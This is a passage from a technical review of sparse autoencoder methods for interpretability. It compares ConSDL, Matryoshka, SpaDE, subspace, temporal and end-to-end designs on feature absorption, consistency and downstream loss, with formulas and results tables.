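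Choi and colleagues then trained ConSDL and six kinds of autoencoder on two small language models and two vision models, at three widths and three levels of sparsity, with three random seeds each. ConSDL's average decoder similarity was 0.84 and its average coefficient correlation 0.78. These are 17.6 and 35.9 per cent above the average of the six alternatives, but that average includes some weak methods. Compared with the alternative that had the best overall average on each measure (MP-SAE for decoder similarity, TopK for coefficient correlation), the gains shrink to 1.9 and 13.3 per cent. Measured against whichever alternative did best on each model, they vary a lot:

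| Model | Decoder similarity | Change from best alternative | Coefficient correlation | Change from best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (vision) | 0.78 | +4.8% | 0.73 | +16.8% |
| DINOv2 (vision) | 0.84 | +1.6% | 0.78 | +14.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.88 | +2.3% | 0.82 | +9.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.85 | −0.8% | 0.77 | +1.1% |

On Pythia-160M, a plain ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty had a coefficient correlation of 0.76, almost the same as ConSDL's. The comparison slightly favours both methods, because Choi and colleagues chose each one's penalty weight from several candidates partly by decoder similarity, whereas the TopK methods used the target number of active latents. More generally, ConSDL's advantage is that it does well on both measures. MP-SAE came close on decoder similarity, with an average of 0.82, but its coefficient correlation was only 0.49.

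### Which part of ConSDL does the work

Removing the encoder is not enough to explain these results. Choi and colleagues tested partial versions of ConSDL on Pythia-160M with 12,288 latents, adjusting λ so that each had roughly 110 to 130 active latents:

| Version | Decoder similarity | Coefficient correlation | Dead latents | Duplicate atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISTA only | 0.29 | 0.17 | 9,767 | 2,144 |
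| FISTA and refitting | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0 | 3,191 |
| FISTA and similarity penalty | 0.30 | 0.16 | 8,652 | 239 |
| All three | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

FISTA alone did far worse than an ordinary autoencoder. Without refitting, it needed a λ twice as large to reach a similar sparsity, and about four-fifths of the latents died. On CLIP, FISTA alone produced no dead latents but more than 9,000 duplicates.

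The similarity penalty slightly lowered the measured consistency. Duplicates inflate that measure, since an atom with many copies easily matches one in another run. When Choi and colleagues removed duplicates from the refitted version before scoring it, its decoder similarity on Pythia fell from 0.84 to 0.79, below the full method's 0.81.

None of these versions added refitting or the similarity penalty to a trained encoder, so the ablation shows that a solver needs both, but not how much an ordinary autoencoder would gain from them.

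Greater consistency did not make individual latents better at identifying labelled properties. On 113 classification tasks, the best single ConSDL latent had an average AUROC (the chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one) of 0.73 on Pythia and 0.74 on GPT-2 small, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for the best alternatives. With five latents per task, ConSDL was 0.01 to 0.02 behind the best alternatives.

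ConSDL's dictionaries also change more with width than those of a ReLU autoencoder. Between 45 and 55 per cent of the consistent atoms in a small ConSDL dictionary had at least two close counterparts in one four times as wide, compared with 12 to 37 per cent for the ReLU autoencoder. On Pythia, for example, a plant latent in the smaller dictionary matched separate latents for species, crops and flowers in the larger one. Choi and colleagues interpret this as the wider dictionary finding finer concepts, but it also means that the dictionary still depends on the width, even when runs at one width agree.

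Solving for each code is much slower than computing it with an encoder. With 12,288 latents on Pythia, training took about 10 microseconds per token on an H100 processor, compared with 1 for a ReLU autoencoder. For the experiment's 500 million tokens, that is about an hour and a half instead of eight minutes, not counting the time to run Pythia itself. Computing codes after training took nearly 60 times as long as with the ReLU encoder. The largest language model tested had about 160 million parameters, and nobody has shown that the gains persist for models with billions of parameters or dictionaries with millions of latents.

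### Poor codes or a poor dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues share the belief that sparse coding is the right framework, but they blame the dictionary more than the encoder. They begin with the number of dimensions needed to recover k active features out of n. Leaving out unknown constants, a nonlinear solver needs k·ln(n/k), as explained earlier, while a linear readout needs about

(k² / ln k) · ln(n/k)

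With a million features and 100 active, these formulas give the 920 and 20,000 dimensions mentioned earlier. With 200 active, they give about 1,700 and 64,000. A model with 4,096 dimensions could then represent every feature as a direction, but linear classifiers could not read them all reliably.

A classifier can hide this weakness by relying on which features usually occur together, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested for compositional generalisation, their term for success on combinations absent from training. They generated activations from known features, ten active at a time. The first feature occurred only alongside features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only alongside features from the second half in the test data. A logistic classifier predicted from the code whether the first feature's strength was above 0.5.

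When FISTA used the true dictionary, the classifier was right about 97 per cent of the time on its codes for every number of features from 50 to 10,000, so the activations did contain the information. When FISTA alternated with dictionary updates, a method called DL-FISTA, accuracy was 92 per cent with up to 500 features, compared with 83 per cent for a linear classifier on the activations. With 10,000 features, however, DL-FISTA's codes had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the true feature strengths.

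Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the encoder's effect from the dictionary's by freezing the dictionaries of trained autoencoders and replacing the encoders with FISTA. The correlation between codes and true strengths mostly stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, whether FISTA started from zeros or from the encoder's codes. DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95 where dictionary learning worked. With 5,000 features, a ReLU autoencoder activated about 120 latents on each input, of which about one was correct, and most of its atoms pointed in the wrong directions. In some of the wider comparisons, replacing the encoder improved the results, especially on new combinations of features, but never enough to match a good dictionary.

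This seems to contradict the case for ConSDL, but Choi and colleagues ran the same kind of test and found the same pattern. They kept each autoencoder's dictionary and recomputed its codes with FISTA:

| Autoencoder | True atoms | Similarity to true dictionary | Coefficient correlation, encoder | Coefficient correlation, FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
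| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Solving for the codes helps a lot when the dictionary is nearly right but hardly at all when it is wrong, so both papers agree that a better solver cannot make up for a bad dictionary after training. They differ on what made the dictionary bad. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that the atoms are wrong by the end of training, but this does not rule out the encoder's codes as the cause. ConSDL's success in the simulations suggests that better codes during training can prevent much of the error, although FISTA alone failed on Pythia, which shows that the codes also need refitting.

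The two papers also disagree about whether dictionary learning breaks down at large sizes, and the amount of data may explain why. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the number of features, they trained on 5,000 activations. With 10,000 features and ten active at a time, each feature occurred in only about five activations. Choi and colleagues used a million activations, so even with 12,288 equally common features, each occurred nearly 5,000 times. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested larger samples only with 100 features. In that test, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 activations raised DL-FISTA's correlation from about 0.5 to 0.98, while a ReLU autoencoder stayed near 0.4 even with 100,000. Their results are good evidence that autoencoders learn worse dictionaries than a solver on small problems, but weak evidence that the solver must fail on large ones.

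Combining the two methods might take less compute. With 100 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues started DL-FISTA from a TopK autoencoder's dictionary, and it reached a correlation of 0.94 within five rounds of updates, compared with about 50 from a random start. This advantage disappeared with 5,000 features, where the autoencoder's dictionary was poor.

On real language models, Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared codes by training a classifier on all the latents at once, for eight text-classification datasets. The average accuracies were:

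| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M, 2,048 latents | Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 latents |
|---|---|---|
| DL-FISTA codes | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| Autoencoder codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, classifiers using DL-FISTA codes beat those using TopK autoencoder codes on all eight datasets, and those using the raw activations on six. On Pythia the differences are tiny, and the dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens, far fewer than autoencoders normally get. A classifier's accuracy on the whole code is weak evidence that any single latent matches a feature. The datasets also do not hold out combinations of properties, so the failure on new combinations, the strongest result in the simulations, remains untested on a real language model.

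## Building the structure of features into the objective

A better solver brings training closer to the lowest loss, but that does not help if the dictionary with the lowest loss is the wrong one. Some researchers argue that it often is, because sparse coding treats features as unrelated. But some features are special cases of others, some take values along a curve or surface, and some persist over many tokens. These researchers want the loss or the encoder to reflect this structure.

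### Absorption

Hierarchies of features cause the best-studied problem. Suppose a child feature, the word "short", occurs only with a parent feature, "starts with S". In a sample, the parent occurs alone on 20 per cent of tokens and with the child on another 10 per cent. Both features have strength 1, and their directions f1 and f2 are perpendicular.

A faithful dictionary has the atoms f1 and f2. An alternative dictionary keeps f1 but gives the pair its own atom, along f1 + f2. The parent's latent then stays off whenever the pair's latent is on:

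| Features present | Share of tokens | Active latents, faithful | Active latents, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average L0 | | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. The alternative has the lower loss under either an L0 or an L1 penalty. For L1, an atom of length one along f1 + f2 needs a strength of √2, so the average sum of strengths is 0.34 for the alternative and 0.4 for the faithful dictionary. TopK has no sparsity penalty, but the alternative still has an advantage because it frees one latent to reconstruct something else.

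In the alternative dictionary, the first latent appears to mean "starts with S" but does not activate on "short". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this failure absorption. A general (parent) latent does not activate on some of its cases because a more specific (child) latent represents them instead. The paper also proved that training can reach absorption gradually. Let the child's atom be f2 + δf1, without fixing its length, and let the parent's encoder row be f1 − δf2. The reconstruction is exact for every δ from 0 to 1, and in this example the average sum of strengths is 0.4 − 0.1δ, so each small step towards full absorption lowers the loss. Because the objective causes absorption, solving for each code separately would not remove it.

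Trained autoencoders behaved as the proof predicts. With four latents and four independent features, an autoencoder recovered every feature. When one feature could occur only alongside another (its parent), its latent absorbed the parent. Absorption was only partial when the parent's strength varied. With both features at full strength, the parent's latent had a strength of 0.22, and it switched off when the parent's strength fell to 0.75.

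In a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one of the 16,384 latents detects words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activates instead. Its atom points only about a fifth as much along the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's atom does, but it activates about five times as strongly on this token. Removing this latent sharply reduced the model's tendency to answer that the word starts with S. Removing it had little effect when Chanin and colleagues first took the "starts with S" component out of its atom. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" direction even though the main latent was inactive.

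To measure how common absorption is, they trained a linear classifier for each first letter and looked for tokens that it classified correctly while all of the letter's main latents were inactive. They counted such a token as absorbed if a single other latent, pointing partly along the classifier's direction, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the fraction of correctly classified tokens that were absorbed.

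Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and the rate rose with both width and sparsity. The measured rate is probably an understatement, because the measure misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share a parent's direction. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for autoencoders, extended the measure to cover both.

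A large sparsity penalty can also cause the reverse problem, where one shared direction replaces several children. *HiPACE* (2026) calls this absorption too. Suppose k children of one family are active and each adds a component of size α to the shared direction. Using the shared direction alone saves k − 1 latents and leaves an error of kα², so it gives a lower loss when the penalty λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1). For two children with α = 0.5, this happens when λ is greater than 0.5.

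### Nested dictionaries

The most widely tested remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. Let w_i be the atom of latent i. The reconstruction from the first m latents is

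x̂_m = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + … + z_m w_m + b_pre

For a list of sizes M that ends with the full width n, the loss is

L = Σ_{m in M} ‖x − x̂_m‖² + α L_aux

where L_aux is the auxiliary loss for dead latents. In the main experiments, M was 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so they do best by representing things that are useful on many tokens. The last group contributes only to the final reconstruction and can be more specific.

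The two-feature example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose M contains the sizes 1 and 2. If the faithful dictionary puts the parent first, its one-latent reconstruction misses only the child, for an average error of 0.1. The absorbing dictionary has an average error of 0.2 at that level, whichever latent comes first, because it misses either both features on the 10 per cent of tokens that have the child or the parent on the 20 per cent where it occurs alone. With a penalty of λ per active latent at each level, the faithful dictionary has the lower total loss if λ is less than 1/3.

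On Gemma 2 2B, nesting greatly reduced absorption. These are the results for dictionaries of 65,536 latents with an average L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka autoencoders with five levels took about 50 per cent longer to train. They were better at removing one labelled concept without disturbing others, and language models could describe their latents about as well as those of BatchTopK. Widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved or preserved almost all of the Matryoshka autoencoders' scores, while other designs often got worse.

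Bussmann and colleagues also followed individual latents in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the matching latent did not respond to "Lily" because that name had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had a latent for each name and a general latent for female words that still responded to both.

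Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs using more than 200 autoencoders. The Matryoshka design scored best on five of the eight metrics despite slightly worse reconstruction, and its advantage grew with width. The two papers share authors and many tests, so they are not fully independent evidence. People chose the hierarchy in the first-letter task in advance, but the experiment on "short" shows that the model uses at least part of it.

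Nesting makes dead latents harder to revive because the usual auxiliary loss trains them all on the error of the full dictionary, but those near the front of the order have to help reduce the much larger error of a small dictionary. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) therefore calculates a separate auxiliary loss at each level, which improved results, especially at low L0. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) reports that MP-SAE's selection of latents one at a time has not reduced absorption.

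### Penalising divided features

Another approach keeps a flat dictionary and penalizes similar latents that divide a feature between them. ConSDL's similarity penalty cannot detect full absorption, because it applies only to latents active on the same input, and an absorbed parent's latent is inactive whenever the child's is active. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares latents across a whole batch of tokens.

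Let Z_i be the list of latent i's strengths across the batch, and let j(i) be the latent whose atom is most similar to atom i. If ρ_i is the cosine similarity of the two atoms, with negative values set to zero, the penalty is

(1/n) · Σ_i ρ_i² (‖Z_i‖₂ + ‖Z_j(i)‖₂)

In a batch of ten tokens from the two-feature example, suppose two tokens show the parent alone and one shows both features. The faithful atoms are perpendicular, so ρ is zero and there is no penalty. The absorbing atoms, f1 and (f1 + f2)/√2, have ρ² = 0.5. Each latent's list of activations has a length of √2, so the penalty is 0.5 × 2√2, or about 1.4. This can outweigh the saving in L0 that favors absorption.

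Part of the pressure comes from the norms of the vectors, because the total norm is usually smaller when a feature's activations are combined in one vector than when they are split between two. Jin and colleagues prove that this total rises with the degree of absorption, but only above a threshold that depends on how often the parent occurs alone. In their trained autoencoders, 88 per cent of 4,555 absorbed pairs met this condition.

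On Gemma 2 2B, adding the penalty to BatchTopK reduced absorption and splitting without worsening the model's predictions from reconstructed activations. Matryoshka autoencoders had even less absorption, but they were the only design tested that made those predictions worse. Without the weight ρ², the penalty pushed unrelated latents together and severely damaged reconstruction.

### The shapes an encoder can detect

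Hierarchy is not the only structure a plain autoencoder can miss. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that the encoder's nonlinearity limits which features a latent can isolate, however well training goes. They describe the nonlinearity as a projection, which replaces the pre-activations u with the nearest point in some set S:

z = the point π in S that minimises ‖π − u‖²

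For ReLU, S contains every vector with no negative entries. For TopK, vectors in S must also have at most k non-zero entries. Projecting (2, −1, 0.5) therefore gives (2, 0, 0.5) with ReLU and (2, 0, 0) with TopK at k = 1. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a step function, and the step function is a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones.

The set S and the encoder matrix determine where in activation space each latent is active. ReLU and JumpReLU latents have flat boundaries, so they can isolate a feature only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else. TopK latents are active in wedge-shaped regions, which can separate features by angle, but TopK gives each feature the same number of latents.

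Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to relax both limits. Its encoder calculates the squared distance from the activation to a learned point for each latent, multiplies the distances by −λ, and projects the results onto the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to 1. The parameter λ controls how sharply a latent's strength falls with distance. If λ = 1 and the squared distances are 0.2, 0.6 and 2, the code is (0.7, 0.3, 0). Only the latents with the nearest points are active, and their number depends on the input.

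They compared SpaDE with ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK in four experiments:

- The first used clusters of points in a plane, each cluster standing for one concept. A straight line could separate the clusters far from the origin but not those near it. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster and at most 0.5 on an inner one. TopK struggled with both, while SpaDE scored 1 on both.
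- The second used five clusters in 128 dimensions, whose points varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded its number of directions. The other designs used more latents on the clusters with more directions.
- The third used a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar. SpaDE had latents that matched parts of speech perfectly, while the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower.
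- The fourth used DINOv2, a vision model, on ten classes of photographs. SpaDE's best latents matched the classes more closely than those of the other designs, and a few matched perfectly.

These experiments show that the encoder's geometry can matter, but their setup favours SpaDE. Each data point belonged to only one concept, whereas a language model's activation is thought to combine many features at once. The strengths of SpaDE's latents always sum to 1, so increasing one means reducing others, which suits exclusive classes better than independent properties. The experiments also did not include BatchTopK, which would avoid at least the limit of a fixed k because its number of active latents varies.

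### Groups of atoms

A feature manifold, such as the circle of weekdays, calls for a different kind of dictionary. Instead of single atoms, a dictionary can have groups of atoms that switch on together, each spanning a small subspace. If W_g is the matrix of atoms in group g and z_g is the list of their strengths, which may be negative, the loss is

‖x − Σ_g W_g z_g‖² + λ Σ_g ‖z_g‖₂

The penalty is the Euclidean length (L2 norm) of each group's vector of activations, instead of the sum of its entries. This discourages using many groups but does not favour using a single atom within a group. For the circle of radius 1 from the discussion of tiling, with λ = 0.1, one group of two perpendicular atoms reconstructs every point exactly, with a total loss of 0.1. The loss for 24 separate atoms spaced around the circle is slightly higher, at 0.106.

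Groups can also remove the reward for absorption. If the parent and child are in the same group, only one group is active whether or not the child is present, so giving the pair its own atom would not reduce the number of active groups. However, the loss no longer identifies the directions within a group, because rotating the group's atoms and changing their strengths to match leaves both the reconstruction and the length of z_g the same. Finding which direction means "short" would require further evidence. Researchers also have to choose the size of the groups, although features may differ in how many dimensions they need.

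*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a subspace dictionary with ordinary ones on GPT-2, holding the total number of atoms at 24,576. This control is sensible because counting each subspace as one unit would give the subspace dictionary extra atoms. The paper tests absorption on first letters and families of related concepts.

### Using the order of tokens

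The losses described so far do not use the order of tokens. The topic of a paragraph usually lasts for many tokens, while the current word changes at every step. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this difference to separate high-level features from the rest. It reserves the first h latents for high-level features and trains their strengths to be similar on adjacent tokens. The other latents have no such constraint and reconstruct what the first group leaves out.

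Similarity alone would have a trivial solution, in which the high-level latents never change. The loss therefore also requires differences between texts. Let u_i be the high-level code of token i and v_i that of the token before it, for N such pairs in a batch. A standard loss of this type, called contrastive, is

−(1/N) · Σ_i ln [ exp(s(u_i, v_i)) / Σ_j exp(s(u_i, v_j)) ]

where s measures similarity. The loss is low when each token's code resembles its own predecessor's more than it resembles the others. If all the codes were identical, it would equal ln N, or about 6.9 for 1,000 pairs. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) writes out a full training objective of this kind:

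L = (0.8 L_full + 0.2 L_H)/2 + L_contrast + 0.0625 L_aux

L_full is the reconstruction error with all latents, and L_H is the error with only the high-level latents, so the objective also contains a two-level Matryoshka loss.

The method assumes that researchers can choose in advance how many latents should change slowly, and that features fall into two classes. A topic, a quotation and a grammatical clause all persist, but for different lengths of time. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* proposes learning a separate timescale for each latent.

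In October 2026, Mencattini and colleagues examined the same issue in vision models, which divide an image into patches and compute an activation for each one. The usual loss amounts to assuming that the codes of different patches are independent. This is false in DINOv2, where a patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of randomly chosen patches from the same image. Mencattini and colleagues blame the assumption for latents that respond to only part of an object.

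Their Spatial-SAE splits the code of each patch i into a smooth part s_i and a local part r_i. Besides the reconstruction error and an L1 penalty on each part, the loss includes

(μ/2) · [ Σ w_ij ‖s_i − s_j‖² + κ Σ_i ‖r_i‖² − Σ w_ij ‖r_i − r_j‖² ]

The sums with w_ij run over pairs of neighbouring patches. The first term makes neighbouring smooth codes agree. The last term rewards differences between neighbouring local codes, so these codes can represent edges and small objects. The middle term stops the local codes from growing without limit.

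On artificial data, Spatial-SAE improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 settings. However, the data came from the same smooth-plus-local model that Spatial-SAE assumes, so the test mainly shows that the method works when its assumption is correct. On DINOv2, its latents covered whole regions more consistently, but it reconstructed fine spatial detail less accurately. Language may need a different prior, because related words can be far apart in a sentence.

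### The case for plain sparsity

The main reason to keep plain sparsity is that each additional assumption can give the dictionary structure that the model lacks. Matryoshka autoencoders provide the clearest evidence. In the two-feature example, tilting the first latent 22.5 degrees from f1 towards f2 lowers the average error at the first level from 0.1 to 0.06, because the latent then reconstructs part of the child as well.

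The second level reduces the tilt but does not eliminate it. A small tilt lowers the first level's error in proportion to the angle, but raises the second level's error only in proportion to the square of the angle. The total loss is therefore lowest when the general latent tilts slightly toward the specific feature.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that an autoencoder too narrow to give every feature its own latent can mix correlated features in one latent. A single latent trained on two independent features learned one of them cleanly, but it mixed the two when one was a special case of the other. It could also mix features that had no such hierarchy and merely tended to occur together. Because the innermost level of a Matryoshka dictionary is narrow, a latent there may look like a general concept when it is only a blend of correlated ones.

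To measure mixing in real language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. Old atoms that contained parts of other features should then move away from the directions that the new latents took over. On Gemma 2 2B, this movement was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it exceeded chance level even at 65,536. With 2,048 latents, the first level of a Matryoshka dictionary is in the range where mixing is worst. Giving the levels different weights can balance mixing against absorption, but Chanin and colleagues could not eliminate both.

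Other priors carry similar risks. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may suppress distinct features with similar directions. Hindupur and colleagues warn that SpaDE can learn special cases instead of general concepts when its codes are too sparse. A temporal loss could keep a latent active after the language model has stopped representing the property. Better scores on interpretability tests do not rule out such errors. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

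Plain sparsity also builds in an assumption, since the L1 penalty treats latents as independent, and this favors certain errors, as the case of "short" shows. A better test of any prior is whether autoencoders trained with it find the assumed structure only where it exists. Researchers could train a Matryoshka autoencoder on artificial features that are correlated but have no hierarchy, or a temporal autoencoder on text with shuffled tokens. If general or persistent latents still appeared, finding them in a real model would be weak evidence that the model itself has that structure.

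## Choosing which errors count

Nested dictionaries and smoothness penalties change what counts as a good code, but they keep the squared reconstruction error, which weights all directions in activation space equally. The language model's later layers, however, amplify some directions and are almost unaffected by others.

Suppose two reconstructions each differ from an activation by 0.1, but in different directions. Later layers amplify the first error tenfold and shrink the second tenfold, so the errors have lengths of 1 and 0.01 at the output. The first error's squared effect is therefore 10,000 times the second's. The autoencoder's squared-error loss is 0.01 for both, so training does not prioritize reducing the first error.

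The weighting of errors matters because real autoencoders leave large errors, and the weighting affects where they fall. Extra width hardly reduces part of this error. If the dictionary could reconstruct every activation exactly, the error would be zero under any weighting.

### The model's own sensitivity

The general remedy is to weight each error by its effect on the model's predictions. Let δ be a small error in the activation x, and let p be the model's probabilities for the next token. Then

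KL(p_x ‖ p_(x+δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀΣJ

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. J is the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores, called logits, with respect to the activation. Σ = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Fisher metric of the next-token distribution and accounts for how changes in the logits affect the probabilities. G is the same metric pulled back to the layer, meaning that it measures changes to the activation by the changes in output they cause. If G were the identity matrix, the formula would give half the ordinary squared error.

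G varies from token to token, partly because Σ depends on how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. With only two possible next tokens, a shift of d in the difference between their logits gives a divergence of about ½p(1 − p)d², where p is the probability of one of them. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two tokens are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99 per cent, so the same shift produces about 25 times more divergence in the first case.

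Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared the formula with 99 measured changes in 11 models. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.95 to 1.22. Picozzi also switched off active latents of an autoencoder for Pythia-410M one at a time. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the 303 resulting changes in output, compared with 0.896 for the latents' strengths. But the formula is an approximation for small changes, and an autoencoder's whole error on a token may not be small.

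Computing G for every token would take a lot of compute. Zaher and colleagues point out the mismatch between squared error and this metric, but their study of layer geometry and scaling did not compute the metric. Noroozi and colleagues used a substitute that needs less compute. They averaged the derivatives of the final layer's activations over 1,000 short prompts, ranked the directions at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B by how strongly later layers amplify them, and kept the top 1,536 of 2,304. This gives these directions a weight of one and the rest zero. On SAEBench, classifiers did better on the projected activations than on the originals. The projection added little to their own autoencoder design, with a slight gain only when classifiers could use very few latents.

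Weighting by output can also make recovery worse. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied the last step of a network, where a fixed matrix turns activations into logits. They generated data from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, with a matrix that amplified some directions up to 100 times more than others. They then trained autoencoders either on the amplified data, which weights errors by their effect on the output, or with the amplification removed. The scores are average cosine similarities with the true directions:

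| Where the true directions were random | Amplification kept | Amplification removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before amplification | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| After amplification | 0.84 | 0.48 |

Training recovered the features best when it used the coordinates in which they were generated. Nobody knows those coordinates for a real language model, so although the model's sensitivity shows which errors affect its predictions, it doesn't necessarily show which weighting will recover its features.

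Besides the next-token prediction, properties that a linear classifier could read from the activations are also worth preserving, and Deshpande (2026) considers these in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose one reconstruction of the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) lengthens the first to 1.5 and leaves the second correct, while another does the reverse. Both have a squared error of 0.25 and one active latent per input, but each distorts the readout of a different coordinate. Adding a penalty for distorted readouts reduced the distortion by about 11 per cent on GPT-2 small, with no increase in reconstruction error. In a test on Pythia, the penalty did not help classifiers restricted to a few latents.

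### Downstream loss

Running the rest of the model avoids the need for any approximation. Downstream loss is the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Researchers often reported it as the fraction of loss recovered, using the loss after setting the activation to zero as the baseline:

(L_zero − L_reconstruction) / (L_zero − L_original)

The 16-million-latent autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained for GPT-4 scored 98.2 per cent on this measure, but GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute when its activations were replaced with the autoencoder's reconstructions.

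The score is high because the baseline is very weak. Setting the residual stream to zero removes nearly everything the model has computed about the token, so L_zero is very high. Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss after zeroing is 12 and the loss with reconstructions is 2.18. The fraction recovered is 9.82/10, or 98.2 per cent. Yet an increase of 0.18 can raise the loss to that of a model trained with far less compute, because late in training even a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss only slightly. The damage is much easier to judge when the loss is converted into the amount of pretraining compute needed to reach it.

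Squared error is still a useful guide to downstream loss within one design. When Gao and colleagues changed only the width, keeping L0 fixed, the increase in downstream loss followed a clean power law in the squared error. The relation differed between designs, and TopK autoencoders had lower downstream loss than others with the same squared error. The relation also no longer held when Gao and colleagues changed the number of active latents after training.

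### End-to-end training

If downstream loss is a better measure, an obvious step is to train on it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this with autoencoders of 46,080 latents on GPT-2 small. At each step they ran the model normally to get its next-token probabilities p. They then ran it again from the chosen layer with the reconstruction in place of the activation, which gave probabilities p̂. The loss was

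L = KL(p̂ ‖ p) + λ‖z‖₁

The gradient passes back through the later layers, but only the autoencoder's weights change. For small errors, this approximates using the sensitivity-weighted error without computing G. The loss has no term that directly compares the activation with its reconstruction.

A second version also compares the activations at later layers. If x_k is the original activation at layer k and x̂_k is the one that results from inserting the reconstruction, the loss gains the term

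β Σ_k ‖x_k − x̂_k‖²

where the sum covers only layers after the one with the autoencoder. Braun and colleagues compared three autoencoders at layer 6 with similar increases in prediction loss:

| Training | Average active latents | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

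End-to-end training needed 60 per cent fewer active latents than squared-error training for about the same damage to predictions. When the training objective also included later layers, it needed 47 per cent fewer and did slightly less damage. Giving the squared-error autoencoder a wider dictionary or twice as much data did not noticeably close the gap. Its dictionary atoms were also more tightly clustered, which suggests that it used more of its dictionary to split features finely. At equal L0, language models could describe latents from squared-error training and from the version with later layers about equally well.

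The main objection to end-to-end training is that the autoencoder can learn to reproduce the model's predictions through different computations. A reconstruction might rely on a transformation in a later layer that the original activation never used. The latents would then explain how the altered model works rather than the original, which is the one people want to understand. Braun and colleagues found signs of this in the pure end-to-end version. It produced later-layer activations much further from the originals than the ordinary autoencoder did, even though the predictions were equally good. Two runs with different random seeds also learned quite different dictionaries, so many sets of directions can apparently produce the same outputs.

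Matching later layers largely fixed both problems. Errors in the last layers were almost as small as with ordinary training, and different seeds learned similar dictionaries. This version is therefore the more convincing of the two, although it reintroduces squared error, which treats all directions equally, at every later layer.

Another limitation of both versions is that their training objectives give little reward for representing a property that the model computes but does not use on the training text. Braun and colleagues describe a direction with little functional importance that the ordinary autoencoder represented faithfully and the version with later layers did not. Omitting such properties may be an advantage for explaining ordinary predictions, but it could be a serious drawback for an auditor looking for behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off.

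*Features that Make a Difference* (2024) adds gradient information to the activation function, so that a latent's effect on the model's output helps determine whether it is active. At a given width and sparsity, its autoencoders preserved more of the model's output, and human reviewers found their latents no harder to interpret.

### A short fine-tune

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long in the GPT-2 experiments. It has to run the later layers forwards and backwards at every step, and it cannot shuffle stored activations from different texts or reuse them for several autoencoders. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained on squared error for most of the run and changed the loss only for the last 25 million tokens:

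L = ½(‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

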